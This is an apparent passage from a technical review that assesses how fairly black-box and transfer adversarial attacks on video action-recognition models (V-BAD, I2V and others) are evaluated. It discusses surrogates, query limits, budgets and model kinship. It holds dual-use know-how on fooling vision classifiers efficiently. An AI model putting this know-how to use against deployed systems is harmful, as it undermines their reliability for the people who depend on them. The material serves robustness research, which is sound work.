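Wei and colleagues began by comparing the features of the two kinds of model. They ran 400 random Kinetics-400 videos through both, averaged the features, and computed the cosine similarity between the averages. For the second, third and fourth blocks of the video models, their supplement gives values of about 0.07 to 0.38, which they describe as similar "to a certain extent". Even that seems to overstate the similarity. Features that are never negative always have a cosine similarity of at least 0, and two long lists of unrelated positive numbers can easily reach 0.5 (independent draws from an exponential distribution do). They also chose the image layers to maximize the similarity. But the two-dimensional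 example shows that a low value doesn't rule out transfer, so this comparison can't settle the question either way.

In a second test, Wei and colleagues computed adversarial videos on one of the video models, NL-101, and measured the average activation of 2,048 channels near the end of both NL-101 and the image model ResNet-101. The activations changed in both models. This test is more relevant than comparing clean features because it measures how the same perturbation affects both networks. But it tests transfer from a video model to an image model, and I2V relies on transfer in the opposite direction.

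The third test ran in the right direction, from image model to video model. As I2V made its 60 changes, Wei and colleagues tracked how far the attacked features had turned from the clean ones in each model. The Pearson correlation between the two curves was close to 1 for NL-101, and between 0.92 and 0.99 for SlowFast-101 and TPN-101.

Those correlations are less impressive than they look. Both curves start close to 1 and tend to fall as the perturbation grows, and any two curves that fall in a similar shape have a high correlation. Pearson correlation also ignores how far each one falls. For example, if the image model's cosine similarity goes from 1.0 to 0.5 to 0.2 during an attack while the video model's goes from 1.00 to 0.95 to 0.92, the correlation is exactly 1, even though the image features have turned by 78 degrees and the video features by only 23. Random noise that grew with each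 step would probably give a high correlation too, so the test needs it as a control. *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (2025) repeats the analysis with BLIP-2, an image-language model, against four video-language models and finds correlations above 0.90 for all four, but the same objection applies.

Wei and colleagues attacked four layers in each image model, from near the input to near the output, and the second or third always transferred best. They measured this on Kinetics-400 video models like those they later attacked, which an attacker without queries could not do. If similarity between networks alone determined transfer, the first layers should transfer best. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) compared 20 convolutional image classifiers, including I2V's four surrogates, and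 found that the earliest layers were the most alike. Early layers detect edges and textures, which most vision networks need, but disturbing them may change little that later layers depend on. The last layers are closely tied to ImageNet's own categories. A middle layer may therefore be the best compromise, but this is a guess that the experiment did not test.

### Do shared features explain the transfer?

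The correlations accompany transfer but don't predict how often it succeeds. Against TPN-101, AlexNet and ResNet-101 both have a correlation of 0.99, but I2V succeeded 60% of the time with AlexNet and 87% with ResNet-101. VGG-16 has the lowest correlation of the four surrogates, 0.95, but did about as well as AlexNet.

Wei and colleagues' comparison with an older attack, dispersion reduction, is better evidence that the way features change matters. Dispersion reduction shrinks the spread of an image model's features instead of turning them away from their original direction. Using ResNet-101 and the same settings, it averaged 41% on Kinetics-400, compared with I2V's 75%. A more direct test would record how far the video model's features turned on each clip and check whether the clips with the largest turns were the ones it got wrong.

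Studies of image classifiers give little support to the idea that attacks transfer because networks have similar features overall. Klause and Bunzel measured this similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares which inputs each network represents similarly. Unlike a direct comparison of features, CKA doesn't change when the features are rotated. They found no attack whose success was consistently related to similarity across all the networks. SqueezeNet, for instance, was most similar to MNASNet, but for some attacks the transfer rate between them was among the lowest. A decision tree given the similarity scores and the number of layers predicted the success of some attacks accurately, but for white-box attacks as a group it did worse than guessing the average.

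This null result also has a weakness, because most of the attacks transferred 92 to 94% of the time, which leaves little variation for similarity to explain. Oddly, these rates are also higher than the 87% that the attacks averaged on the models they were computed on. But *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a large study of attacks in real computer vision settings, similarly concludes that "surrogate similarity" is not a suitable concept for describing transfer, or at least not a straightforward one. Pretraining made surrogates more accurate in that study, but the paper suggests that it also made their decision boundaries less like the target's.

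A more promising explanation is that pixel changes that raise one model's loss also tend to raise the other's, whatever their features look like. This tends to happen when the models have high gradient similarity, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) measured in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* as the cosine similarity between the surrogate's and the victim's loss gradients with respect to the input. They combined it with the surrogate's smoothness, or how little its gradient changes as the input changes. A smooth surrogate's gradient remains a good guide further from the clean image.

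Across surrogates trained in different ways on two image collections, the correlations with transfer success were as follows:

| Property | Correlation with transfer success |
|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.59 to 0.92 |
| Smoothness of the surrogate | 0.41 to 0.77 |
| How often the attack fools the surrogate itself | −0.16 to 0.20 |

Gradient similarity and smoothness together accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in success. The last row suggests that the success of attacks on a surrogate may be a poor reason to choose it.

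Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on transfer. The bound includes a penalty that grows with √(2 − 2S), where S is the lowest gradient similarity over the data. The square root is the distance between two gradients of length 1, so the penalty disappears when they point the same way.

Applying this to I2V conflicts with Jiang and colleagues' gradient measurements, which imply that an attack without queries should have failed. Differences between the two attacks may explain the discrepancy. In an untargeted attack, V-BAD uses random target features, which make the direction of its pattern partly arbitrary. The two attacks were also tested on different victim models.

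The size of the budget may also matter. A gradient at the clean clip describes the effect of a very small change, but I2V can change every value by up to 16/255. When Zhang and colleagues raised the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, gradient similarity predicted success less well and smoothness predicted it better. For the VGG-16 victim, the correlation between success and gradient similarity fell from 0.92 to 0.82, while the correlation between success and smoothness rose from 0.61 to 0.77.

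A tester can't apply their exact measure to I2V, because the image model has no loss for a video label. But a tester with the video model's weights could compute the cosine similarity between I2V's perturbation and the video model's gradient at several points during the attack, then check whether the similarity is higher for clips on which the attack succeeds.

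## When is a comparison between two attacks fair?

In the papers that introduced them, V-BAD and I2V both outperformed most of the other attacks tested. The attacks compared with V-BAD used no image model, while the best-equipped of those compared with I2V used a video model. The published scores therefore reflect differences in resources as well as methods.

### Rivals without an image model

Jiang and colleagues compared V-BAD with two query attacks, P-BAD and SR-BAD, which they made by modifying V-BAD to work like earlier image attacks. Both replace the image model's pattern with the static pattern of plus signs. P-BAD also drops the patches and estimates the gradient separately for every pixel value, using 96 queries per estimate instead of 48. SR-BAD keeps the patches but scatters each patch's values randomly across the clip.

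The attacked models were I3D and CNN+LSTM. CNN+LSTM extracts features from each frame with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 and combines them over time with a recurrent network. The table shows results for targeted attacks on UCF-101, with one video per class. The query averages count each failed attack as 300,000 queries, which was the limit.

| Attack | Success on I3D | Queries per video, I3D | Success on CNN+LSTM | Queries per video, CNN+LSTM |
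|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-BAD | 98.0% | 65,000 | 93.1% | 99,000 |
| P-BAD | 96.0% | 113,000 | 60.4% | 215,000 |
| SR-BAD | 96.0% | 77,000 | 45.5% | 231,000 |

All three attacks nearly always succeeded against I3D. Against CNN+LSTM, V-BAD succeeded on 94 of the 101 videos, P-BAD on 61 and SR-BAD on 46. The order was the same on Kinetics-400, where the success rates against CNN+LSTM were 97%, 85% and 73%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that V-BAD's patterns transfer better to CNN+LSTM because that model contains an ordinary image network. ResNet-50, one of V-BAD's three image models, is a smaller relative of that network.

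These results show that an attacker using V-BAD with three image models does better than one using P-BAD or SR-BAD with no image models. They don't show how much of the lead comes from the image models, because the attacks also differ in how they use patches. P-BAD has none, and SR-BAD scatters them. The random-sign run in V-BAD's ablation isolates the effect of the image models, but it covered only 20 videos.

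Even if the image models account for the whole lead, V-BAD might be a poor way to use them. Suya and colleagues tested this possibility for ODS-RGF, an attack on image classifiers that uses gradients from surrogate models to choose the directions in which it queries the victim. Its inventors had shown that it needed fewer queries than Square Attack, a random search that uses no surrogate. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates. Their version, Hybrid-Square, first runs an ordinary transfer attack using the surrogates, then runs Square Attack only on the images on which the transfer attack fails.

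| Attack | Use of the four surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | none | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | to choose query directions | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | to compute a starting point | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needed about half as many queries as plain Square Attack but more than ten times as many as Hybrid-Square, so the surrogates could have saved far more queries than ODS-RGF saved with them. Suya and others had published the approach behind this better baseline before ODS-RGF appeared.

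Most of the saving probably came from images that needed no search at all. If the transfer attack fools a share t of the inputs at a cost of one query, and the query attack needs q queries on average for each of the others, then

average queries = 1 + (1 − t) · q

With q = 2,317, an average of 117 implies that t was about 95%. This assumes the remaining images were no harder than average. They probably were harder, so t may have been higher.

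### The missing control for V-BAD

The equivalent test for V-BAD would give P-BAD and SR-BAD the same three ImageNet networks. For an untargeted attack, the tester would compute an I2V-style perturbation on those networks, submit the perturbed video, and run the query attack only if the victim still labelled it correctly. For a targeted attack, the tester would move each frame's features towards those of a video from the target class, as V-BAD does. The budget of 0.05 and the limit of 300,000 queries would stay the same, and the first submission would count as a query.

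In V-BAD's untargeted results on Kinetics-400, all the attacks succeeded on every video, so their average query counts are directly comparable. Against I3D, SR-BAD averaged 1,496 queries and V-BAD 1,012. By the formula above, a transfer attack that fooled about 32% of the videos would lower SR-BAD's average to V-BAD's. Against CNN+LSTM, where the averages were 1,181 and 293, it would have to fool about 75%.

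I2V's success rates on Kinetics-400 were mostly between those two figures or above them, but it attacked different models and had a larger budget. The control's result is therefore hard to predict, though V-BAD's lead over SR-BAD seems more likely to disappear on I3D than on CNN+LSTM. Unlike the random-sign run, the control would test whether V-BAD uses the image models better than a simpler attack does.

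A fair comparison should also include attacks that use only the predicted label, because an attacker who sees a score can ignore it. Suya and colleagues studied targeted attacks on images in which the attacker, as with V-BAD, sees only the top label and its score, with a limit of 100,000 queries. They adapted Square Attack to this setting, and it clearly beat the older NES attack, whose scheme V-BAD borrows for its targeted version. But a third attack, SignFlip, mostly beat both without using the score.

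### Rivals with a video model

I2V's main baseline, dispersion reduction, used the same image models as I2V. It was designed to transfer attacks from one vision task to another, and Wei and colleagues adapted it because nobody had tried to transfer attacks from image models to video models without querying the video model. On UCF-101, with ResNet-101 as the surrogate, dispersion reduction succeeded 20% of the time and I2V succeeded 62% of the time.

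This comparison is fair in one respect, because both attacks have the same information, but dispersion reduction is a weak baseline because it only flattens the features. A closer baseline would push the features as far as possible from their clean values in plain distance, ignoring angle. That would show whether I2V's cosine objective matters or whether any attack that moves the features away from their clean values would do about as well. Random noise at the full budget would also be a useful baseline. Suya and colleagues report that Square Attack's first query, which adds random noise before the attacker gets any feedback, fooled an image classifier about 35% of the time.

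Wei and colleagues also compared the ensemble version of I2V with ten attacks computed on a video surrogate (NL-101, SlowFast-101 or TPN-101). They strengthened each perturbation from these ten attacks with a further fine-tuning step, then averaged the success rates over victim models whose architecture differed from the surrogate's. They call the comparison unfair because I2V uses no video model.

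I2V's wins are more convincing because the comparison favored its rivals. The I2V ensemble had a higher success rate on both Kinetics-400 and UCF-101 when the rivals used NL-101 or SlowFast-101. If everything else is equal, an attacker that wins with fewer resources must have a better method. In V-BAD's comparison, by contrast, the winner also had more resources.

The comparison was not quite equal, however, because the I2V ensemble combined four networks while each rival used one. Wei and colleagues didn't test a rival that combined several video models. The choice of video surrogate also mattered, as the rivals did better than I2V on Kinetics-400 when they used TPN-101. Wei and colleagues think this is because TPN-101 captures motion that image models miss.

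### Settings chosen on the victims

As with the layers, Wei and colleagues chose I2V's step size (0.005) and number of steps by testing them on Kinetics-400 video models like those they later attacked. They then used the same settings for dispersion reduction, the rival attack, so only I2V ran with settings chosen to suit it.

Wei and colleagues made the UCF-101 victim models by fine-tuning the Kinetics-400 models, so the UCF-101 results are not an independent check. A layer that happens to work well against a model before fine-tuning may well work against it afterwards.

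The advantage from luck alone is probably small. With 400 videos and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. Picking the best of four equally good layers would add about one standard error to the reported rate, and trying more step sizes would add a little more. By comparison, I2V's lead over dispersion reduction on Kinetics-400 was about 34 points. But this calculation covers only chance differences between samples of videos. The chosen settings may also suit these six related networks particularly well, and testing on more videos would not reveal that.

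Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, used a cleaner procedure for attacks on image classifiers. Their benchmark, TA-Bench, tunes each attack on 500 images and scores it on 5,000 others. They also tested the tuned attacks on 15 victim models that were not used in the tuning. Their conclusions held, except that a different attack performed best.

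Tuning an image-to-video attack on separate videos and victim models solves the statistical problem, but an attacker who has only image models couldn't do this. If the claim is that image models alone are enough, the attacker has to choose the settings on image models too, for example by checking which layer transfers best from one image classifier to another.

### Equal iterations are not equal effort

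Researchers often compare transfer attacks by giving each the same number of iterations. This can be unfair because one iteration of a complicated attack can take many times as much computing as one iteration of a simple one. Suya and colleagues argue that an attacker cares about success within the time available and has no reason to stop after a preset number of iterations.

Researchers ran targeted attacks on DenseNet-201, an image classifier, first for 100 iterations instead of the usual 40 and then for 30 minutes per batch of five images. The MIDI-FGSM attack did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM when both ran for the same number of iterations, but better when both ran for the same time, because it was nearly twice as fast. With enough iterations, MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and it still took less time than a third attack, Admix-FGSM, needed for 40 iterations.

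An attacker who can't query the victim doesn't know when to stop, though. In these experiments, the attacks fooled the surrogates almost immediately, long before they reached their best success rate on the victim. Against an image classifier trained to resist attacks, success peaked at around ten iterations, while the loss on the surrogates kept increasing. A tester who reports the best iteration for each attack therefore assumes the attacker knows when to stop.

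Query counts also leave out the attacker's own computing. With three image models, V-BAD took about a thousand steps on average in its ablation. Each step required a forward and backward pass through each model for every frame, so if the clips had 32 frames, one attack took about 100,000 such passes. P-BAD and SR-BAD need no such passes. This computing hardly matters to an attacker who pays for each query, but it may determine which attack is best for someone who can run the victim model on their own machine but can't see its weights.

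Suya and colleagues found such a reversal between two image attacks that query a model and use only the labels it returns. BayesOpt, which models the results of past queries to choose the next one, did better than RayS when the attacker could make only a few queries. But RayS did much better when they plotted success against local running time.

### Different budgets and file formats

I2V's budget of 16/255 is about a quarter larger than V-BAD's 0.05. This alone means their headline success rates can't be compared, and V-BAD also uses queries and was tested on different victims. A larger budget can raise success rates substantially. In tests by Suya and colleagues, untargeted transfer attacks on ordinary image classifiers succeeded close to 100% of the time at 16/255, but some succeeded less than 60% of the time at 8/255.

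A large budget also hides differences between attacks. If every attack succeeds almost every time, the tester can't tell which is stronger. Suya and colleagues recommend adding harder tests, such as smaller budgets, targeted attacks and victim models trained to resist attack. Against one model trained this way, the success rates of the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points.

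Wang and colleagues point out that many researchers test perturbed images as floating-point numbers, but a real attacker usually has to send an image file, in which every value is a whole number from 0 to 255. They recommend saving the images as files before testing them.

This advice matters more for V-BAD than for I2V. An I2V perturbation can change values by several 8-bit steps, so rounding has little effect on it. V-BAD's trial queries make far smaller changes. In an untargeted attack, σ is 0.001 and each patch direction has length 1, spread over 2,352 values if the frames are 224 by 224 pixels. A typical trial then changes each value by about 0.00002, or one two-hundredth of an 8-bit step. If the attacker started from an ordinary 8-bit clip, rounding would erase the changes made in the first trials. The targeted version's trial steps are a thousand times smaller still. V-BAD's published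 query counts therefore apply to a victim model that accepts unrounded numbers. Against one that accepts only video files, the attacker would need larger trial steps and possibly many more queries.

### What happened when researchers reran the attacks

Large comparisons of attacks on image classifiers under common settings suggest that many reported improvements came from unequal tests. TA-Bench compares more than 30 transfer attacks under a perturbation budget of 8/255, using ten image models in turn as surrogates and victims.

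Li and colleagues examined three attacks, IR, VT and TAIG. Each is based on a different theory of why perturbations transfer, but each also averages gradients over several randomly altered copies of the image. VT, for instance, computes 20 gradients at every iteration. They built a simple baseline for each attack, with the same kind of random changes and the same number of gradient computations but without the theory. Each baseline was stronger than the attack it imitated, so the attacks probably worked because of the averaging.

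Li and colleagues also changed the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into pixel changes. Most researchers had tested their new methods with the basic iterative attack. Li and colleagues added five known improvements, including momentum, added noise and random resizing, and reran the attacks with the result. The table gives the average accuracy of the victim models under three attacks that, like I2V, work on a middle layer of the surrogate. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

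| Attack | Victims' accuracy, basic optimiser | Victims' accuracy, stronger optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser alone | 91.6% | 42.4% |
| NAA | 72.7% | 42.6% |
| ILA++ | 79.9% | 41.5% |
| FIA | 80.1% | 54.1% |

NAA lowered accuracy by 19 points with the basic optimiser but made no difference with the stronger one. FIA clearly helped the basic optimiser but clearly weakened the stronger one. An attack called SE still helped with the stronger optimiser. When the surrogate was a vision transformer called DeiT, SE brought the victims' accuracy down to 18.6%, compared with 36.6% for the stronger optimiser alone. Li and colleagues also found that their own attack was the best of those that retrain the surrogate, so it would be good for others to confirm that result.

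I2V's 34-point lead over dispersion reduction comes from a test with a single plain optimiser. TA-Bench gives a reason to repeat that test with momentum, noise and resizing added to both attacks, because NAA's lead over the basic attack had also looked secure until TA-Bench. I2V's lead is large, so it might survive.

Wang and colleagues' 2026 review covers more than 100 transfer attacks. Its tests use 1,000 images, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and, for most attacks, ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Wang and colleagues mainly object that some newer attacks do worse than older ones that the newer papers should have included as baselines. VMI-FGSM, an older attack, had an average success rate of 52.7% over eight classifiers and five defences, while two later attacks of the same type, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Among attacks that alter the input image, the early DEM averaged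 68.1% and the later MaskBlock 41.8%.

In the first example, the review by Wang and colleagues is good evidence that the newer attacks do not beat VMI-FGSM at equal iterations, but it doesn't show which would do better with equal computing. VMI-FGSM is VT combined with momentum. Wang and colleagues gave untargeted attacks ten iterations each, so if VMI-FGSM kept its usual 20 gradients per iteration, it used roughly 20 times as much computing as a simpler attack. TA-Bench had shown that averaging these extra gradients can account for VT's success. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much computing attacks use.

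Wang and colleagues also advise against directly comparing attacks from different categories, such as those that improve the gradient and those that transform the image, because an attacker can combine them. Suya and colleagues would instead group attacks by what the attacker knows. That grouping is better suited to judging a threat, because an attacker who has one surrogate and no queries may choose from any category. Wang and colleagues' advice makes sense for judging a new method, because a gradient method that loses to an image transformation may still be useful if adding it improves that transformation.

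### The case for a strict query limit

V-BAD's limit of 300,000 queries per video seems unrealistic for most real systems. In *Query Efficient Cross-Dataset Transferable Black-Box Attack on Action Recognition*, Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) argue for a strict limit for two reasons. Video models take a lot of computation to run, so making many queries is less practical than it is for image models. With enough queries, an attacker could also in theory estimate the distribution of the victim's training data, and the victim would then hardly be a black box.

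The paper's own attack receives only a label from the victim model. Its surrogate is a video model trained on UCF-101, and the victims are trained on Kinetics-400. For each query, the attacker picks a direction in the surrogate's feature space at right angles to all the previous ones. A single gradient step then perturbs the clip to move its features in that direction. If the victim still gives the correct label, the attacker discards the perturbation and tries another direction. The perturbation budget was 4/255.

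The main competing attack, LL-FGSM, pushes the surrogate's prediction towards the class it scores as least likely. With more queries, the attack tries the surrogate's other classes one by one, up to 100. The table shows the share of correctly classified videos that each attack caused to be misclassified.

| Queries allowed | New attack | LL-FGSM | Random perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1% | 16.6% | – |
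| 10 | 29.1% | 23.3% | – |
| 100 | 32.8% | 24.5% | – |
| 1,000 | 34.7% | – | 5.4% |

The first ten queries helped the attack far more than the next 990. A tester who reported only the result after 1,000 queries would miss this early gain, which is what an attacker with few attempts most needs to know about.

The same results also show how easily a comparison can become unequal. Gupta and colleagues report a lead of 12 percentage points over transfer attacks, but they gave their attack ten queries and the transfer attacks one. The lead is half a point when each attack gets one query and about six points when each gets ten. They also report an "attack success rate" that counts videos the victim model already misclassified. By that measure, their attack scores 50.1% with one query instead of 17.1%, and random perturbations score 43.1%.

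A strict query limit favors some types of attack over others. V-BAD uses 48 queries for each step, so it can't complete even one step with a limit of ten. With a limit of 1,000 it would do well against some victim models, since its untargeted attacks on CNN+LSTM needed only 293 queries on average on Kinetics-400. The choice of a single limit, whether low or high, can therefore determine which attack does better before any test is run. It is fairer to report success at several limits, such as 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, so readers can look at the one that matches the attacker they are worried about.

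### Query attacks that need no image model

P-BAD and SR-BAD were reasonable baselines when V-BAD was the first black-box attack on video models. They are now weak ones, because later query attacks exploit the structure of video without using an image model. Besides the motion-based and geometric attacks described earlier, these include one that Wei and colleagues developed before I2V, which perturbs only a subset of frames chosen by simple rules. Reinforcement-learning attacks train an agent to make such choices, rewarding it based on the victim model's responses.

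All of these reduce the number of queries by narrowing the search, as V-BAD does, but they need different resources. The geometric attack needs only the clip and the victim's scores. The motion-based attack also needs an estimate of movement, and if that comes from a trained network, the attacker is using another pretrained model. A reinforcement-learning agent has to be trained on a model's outputs. If that model is the victim, the training queries belong in the total, even if they used other videos. If it is a different video model, the attacker has a video surrogate.

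Attacks also differ in the feedback they need from the victim model. Gupta and colleagues left the motion-based and geometric attacks out of their comparison because both need the model's scores, while their own attack uses only labels. This was fair to their attack, but leaving the same two out of a new comparison with V-BAD would be harder to defend, since V-BAD also uses scores. In an untargeted attack, the top label and its score are enough feedback for all three until the label changes.

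A control like the random-sign run could compare these attacks directly by taking the search directions from an image model, then from motion, then from geometric transformations. It should also test the image model and motion together, because an attacker with an image model can also compute motion from the clip. If the combination needs no fewer queries than motion alone, the image model adds nothing against that victim model, even if V-BAD outperforms P-BAD.

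## When is a comparison between two video models fair?

An experiment that compares attacks usually compares victims as well. One victim can look less robust than another because it resembles the surrogate more closely, as in the invented example of models A and B. This similarity, called model kinship, comes from shared weights, architecture or training data.

### How V-BAD reverses a ranking

Jiang and colleagues' untargeted results for V-BAD show how much the choice of attack can matter. The table gives the average number of queries per successful attack for V-BAD and for SR-BAD, which uses no image model.

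| Dataset | Victim | SR-BAD | V-BAD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | CNN+LSTM | 8,674 | 784 | 11.1 |
| UCF-101 | I3D | 5,143 | 3,642 | 1.4 |
| Kinetics-400 | CNN+LSTM | 1,181 | 293 | 4.0 |
| Kinetics-400 | I3D | 1,496 | 1,012 | 1.5 |

The choice of attack can change which model looks more robust. On UCF-101, SR-BAD needs 1.7 times as many queries against CNN+LSTM as against I3D, which makes CNN+LSTM look more robust, but V-BAD reverses the ranking, needing 4.6 times as many against I3D as against CNN+LSTM. On Kinetics-400, I3D is harder to fool under both attacks, but the gap is a factor of 1.3 under SR-BAD and 3.5 under V-BAD.

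V-BAD's patterns may work well against CNN+LSTM because it contains an ImageNet network much like V-BAD's own. But CNN+LSTM also processes each frame separately, as an image model would, so patterns computed frame by frame might work well against it even if no part of it had been trained on ImageNet.

I3D probably started from ImageNet weights too. Jiang and colleagues used a ready-made pretrained I3D model, and Wei and colleagues note that I3D usually reuses the design and parameters of an ImageNet network. Developers can also train I3D from scratch, so this model's origin is uncertain. If it did start from ImageNet weights, both victims in V-BAD's comparison are related to the surrogates, one more closely than the other, and ImageNet ancestry alone can't explain why the ratio is 11 for one victim and 1.4 for the other.

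The ratios also reflect any loss caused by SR-BAD scattering its patches, so only running the random-sign control against both victim models would isolate the image models' contribution.

### Splitting a table into three effects

I2V offers a better view of the problem, because Wei and colleagues tried every surrogate on every victim. These are the success rates on Kinetics-400, in percent, with averages added:

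| Surrogate | NL-101 | NL-50 | SlowFast-101 | SlowFast-50 | TPN-101 | TPN-50 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44.0 | 54.8 | 61.5 | 59.5 | 59.8 | 69.5 | 58.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 56.3 | 64.5 | 74.8 | 77.0 | 87.3 | 90.3 | 75.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 37.8 | 51.0 | 62.5 | 60.3 | 55.5 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| VGG-16 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 70.5 | 55.3 |
| Average | 44.3 | 54.1 | 64.1 | 63.9 | 65.4 | 72.2 | 60.7 |

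I2V fools SlowFast-101 more often than it fools TPN-101 when the surrogate is SqueezeNet (62.5% against 55.5%), but less often when the surrogate is ResNet-101 (74.8% against 87.3%). Anyone who tested with only one of these surrogates would therefore get a robustness ranking that depended on which one they chose.

A standard way to analyse such a table is to write each entry as a sum:

success rate = overall average + surrogate effect + victim effect + interaction

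The surrogate effect is the row's average minus the overall average, and the victim effect is the column's average minus the overall average. The interaction is the remainder, which is specific to each pair. ResNet-101 has a surrogate effect of +14.3 points and TPN-101 has a victim effect of +4.7. Adding these to the overall average of 60.7% gives a predicted success rate of 79.7%. The actual rate is 87.3%, so the interaction is about +7.5 points.

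| Surrogate and victim | Predicted from averages | Observed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, TPN-101 | 79.7% | 87.3% | +7.5 |
| ResNet-101, SlowFast-101 | 78.5% | 74.8% | −3.7 |
| SqueezeNet, TPN-101 | 59.0% | 55.5% | −3.5 |
| SqueezeNet, SlowFast-101 | 57.7% | 62.5% | +4.8 |

Averaged over the four surrogates, the two victims differ by only 1.3 points, so the interactions decide which one comes out ahead.

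Over the whole table, though, the interactions are fairly small. If we square each effect and sum over the 24 entries, the victims account for 50% of the variation, the surrogates for 43% and the interactions for 7%. With every surrogate, NL-101 is the hardest model to fool and NL-50 is the second hardest. A single surrogate would have been enough to show this, but not to order SlowFast-101 and TPN-101, which are close together.

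Some of the interaction is also luck. With 400 videos, the 7-point gap under SqueezeNet is about two standard errors, so that ordering on its own could be a fluke. The swing between the two surrogates, 19.5 points, is more than four standard errors. (These figures treat the success rates as independent, which is only roughly right because every model saw the same videos.)

The reversal is sharper on UCF-101. With AlexNet, SqueezeNet or VGG-16 as the surrogate, TPN-101 is the hardest of the six models to fool, with attacks succeeding 22 to 29% of the time. With ResNet-101, the success rate against it rises to 61%, and only two of the other models are fooled more often. By the same calculation, the surrogates account for 59% of the variation, the victims for 29% and the interactions for 12%, though with only 101 videos, chance could produce perhaps two-thirds of the interaction share. The choice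 of surrogate matters about twice as much here as the choice of victim, which is a problem for anyone using the table to choose among the victim models.

### When every victim is a ResNet

All six victims in this table have a 3D ResNet backbone, so if being related to ResNet-101 makes a victim easier to fool, it does so for all six. That would raise the whole ResNet-101 row, so it would count as a surrogate effect rather than an interaction. ResNet-101's 14-point advantage may mean that it is a good surrogate in general, or that it is related to every victim in the test. We can't tell which from this table, because no victim comes from another family.

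Wei and colleagues suggest that the two-dimensional ResNet-101 does better than the other image networks because it has more features in common with the 3D ResNet-101 inside the video models. If the match in depth matters, ResNet-101's lead over the other surrogates should be larger against victims with 101 layers than against victims with 50. On Kinetics-400 the lead averages 19.8 points against the 101-layer victims and 18.4 against the 50-layer ones, which is practically the same. On UCF-101 it is 26.3 against 19.7, but 101 videos are too few to reliably distinguish that difference from zero. ResNets in general may still have useful features in common, but there is little sign that the exact depth matters.

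The lead also depends on the attack. When Wei and colleagues ran dispersion reduction on UCF-101 with the same surrogates and victims as in the I2V test, and hence the same family relationships, ResNet-101 averaged about 20% and AlexNet about 21%.

Attacks computed on a ResNet surrogate may succeed much less often against models outside the ResNet family. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), a study of attacks on image classifiers, reports that earlier attacks computed on an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had very poor success rates against the transformers ViT and Swin. A tester who ranked 3D ResNets and video transformers with that surrogate might conclude that the transformers are robust when they are only unrelated to the surrogate. Testing image classifiers with one ordinary ResNet-50 is nevertheless common, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that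 changing only the surrogate can produce high success rates under the same protocol.

However, a surrogate can be strong without sharing the victim's architecture family. Adversarial training means training a network on attacked images to make it resist them. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that networks trained this way are better surrogates than ordinary ones, both within their own architecture family and across families. In the decomposition above, this advantage belongs to the surrogate, so it should have little effect on how the victims rank.

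Two models can share an architecture without sharing weights. Wei and colleagues report that they trained their video models from scratch on Kinetics-400, which would rule out inherited ImageNet weights. In a companion study of the same six designs, *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the same four researchers instead downloaded ready-made Kinetics models from GluonCV, a public library. Two models with the same name and architecture and similar accuracy can therefore have been trained from different starting weights, and a success rate listed only by architecture doesn't show the difference.

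### Which videos count

Wei and colleagues used only videos that all six victim models classified correctly. As a side effect, this rule selects easy videos and helps accurate models more than inaccurate ones.

Which of two models looks more robust can depend on the score the tester reports. Suppose model A labels 60 of 100 videos correctly and model B labels 85 correctly, including all of A's 60. An attack fools each model on 30 of the 60 videos they both get right. It also fools B on 20 of the 25 videos that only B gets right, because those are harder and B is less confident about them. On the 60 shared videos, the attack's success rate is 50% against both models, so they look equally robust. On all the videos each model gets right, the rate is 50% against A and 59% against B, so A looks more robust. Robust accuracy, the share of all 100 videos that a model still labels correctly under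 attack, is 30% for A and 35% for B, so B looks more robust.

None of the three is wrong, but the shared sample is poorly suited to a lasting ranking because it changes whenever someone adds a model. The models attacked in the I2V paper had similar clean accuracies on Kinetics-400, from 75% to 80%, so the effect there is probably modest. In the benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues, clean accuracy ranges from 47% for R(2+1)D, an older convolutional design, to 87% for UniFormerV2, a transformer. A shared sample could keep at most 47% of the videos, and which ones it kept would depend largely on which ones R(2+1)D classifies correctly.

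### What shared pretraining does

The closest thing to a controlled test of kinship between models used deepfake detectors, which classify images of faces as real or manipulated. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five sets of training images. It then used each detector as a surrogate to attack all the others, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

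To measure the effect of a shared backbone, they grouped the surrogate-victim pairs so that, within each group, all surrogates had the same pretraining and training data, and so did all victims. Within each group, they subtracted the average success rate of pairs with different backbones from that of pairs with the same backbone, then averaged these differences over all groups. They treated the other properties similarly, because a simple average over all ImageNet-trained pairs, for instance, could differ from the average over the remaining pairs for reasons other than ImageNet training.

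The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the success rate of two attacks. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, is designed to find any perturbation that fools the surrogate. CW-EOT is designed to find one that still works after small random rotations, shifts, changes of size and added noise.

| Property shared by surrogate and victim | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
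| Exact backbone | +22.3 | +13.5 |
| Pretraining | +9.4 | +21.3 |
| Training data | +3.2 | +19.0 |
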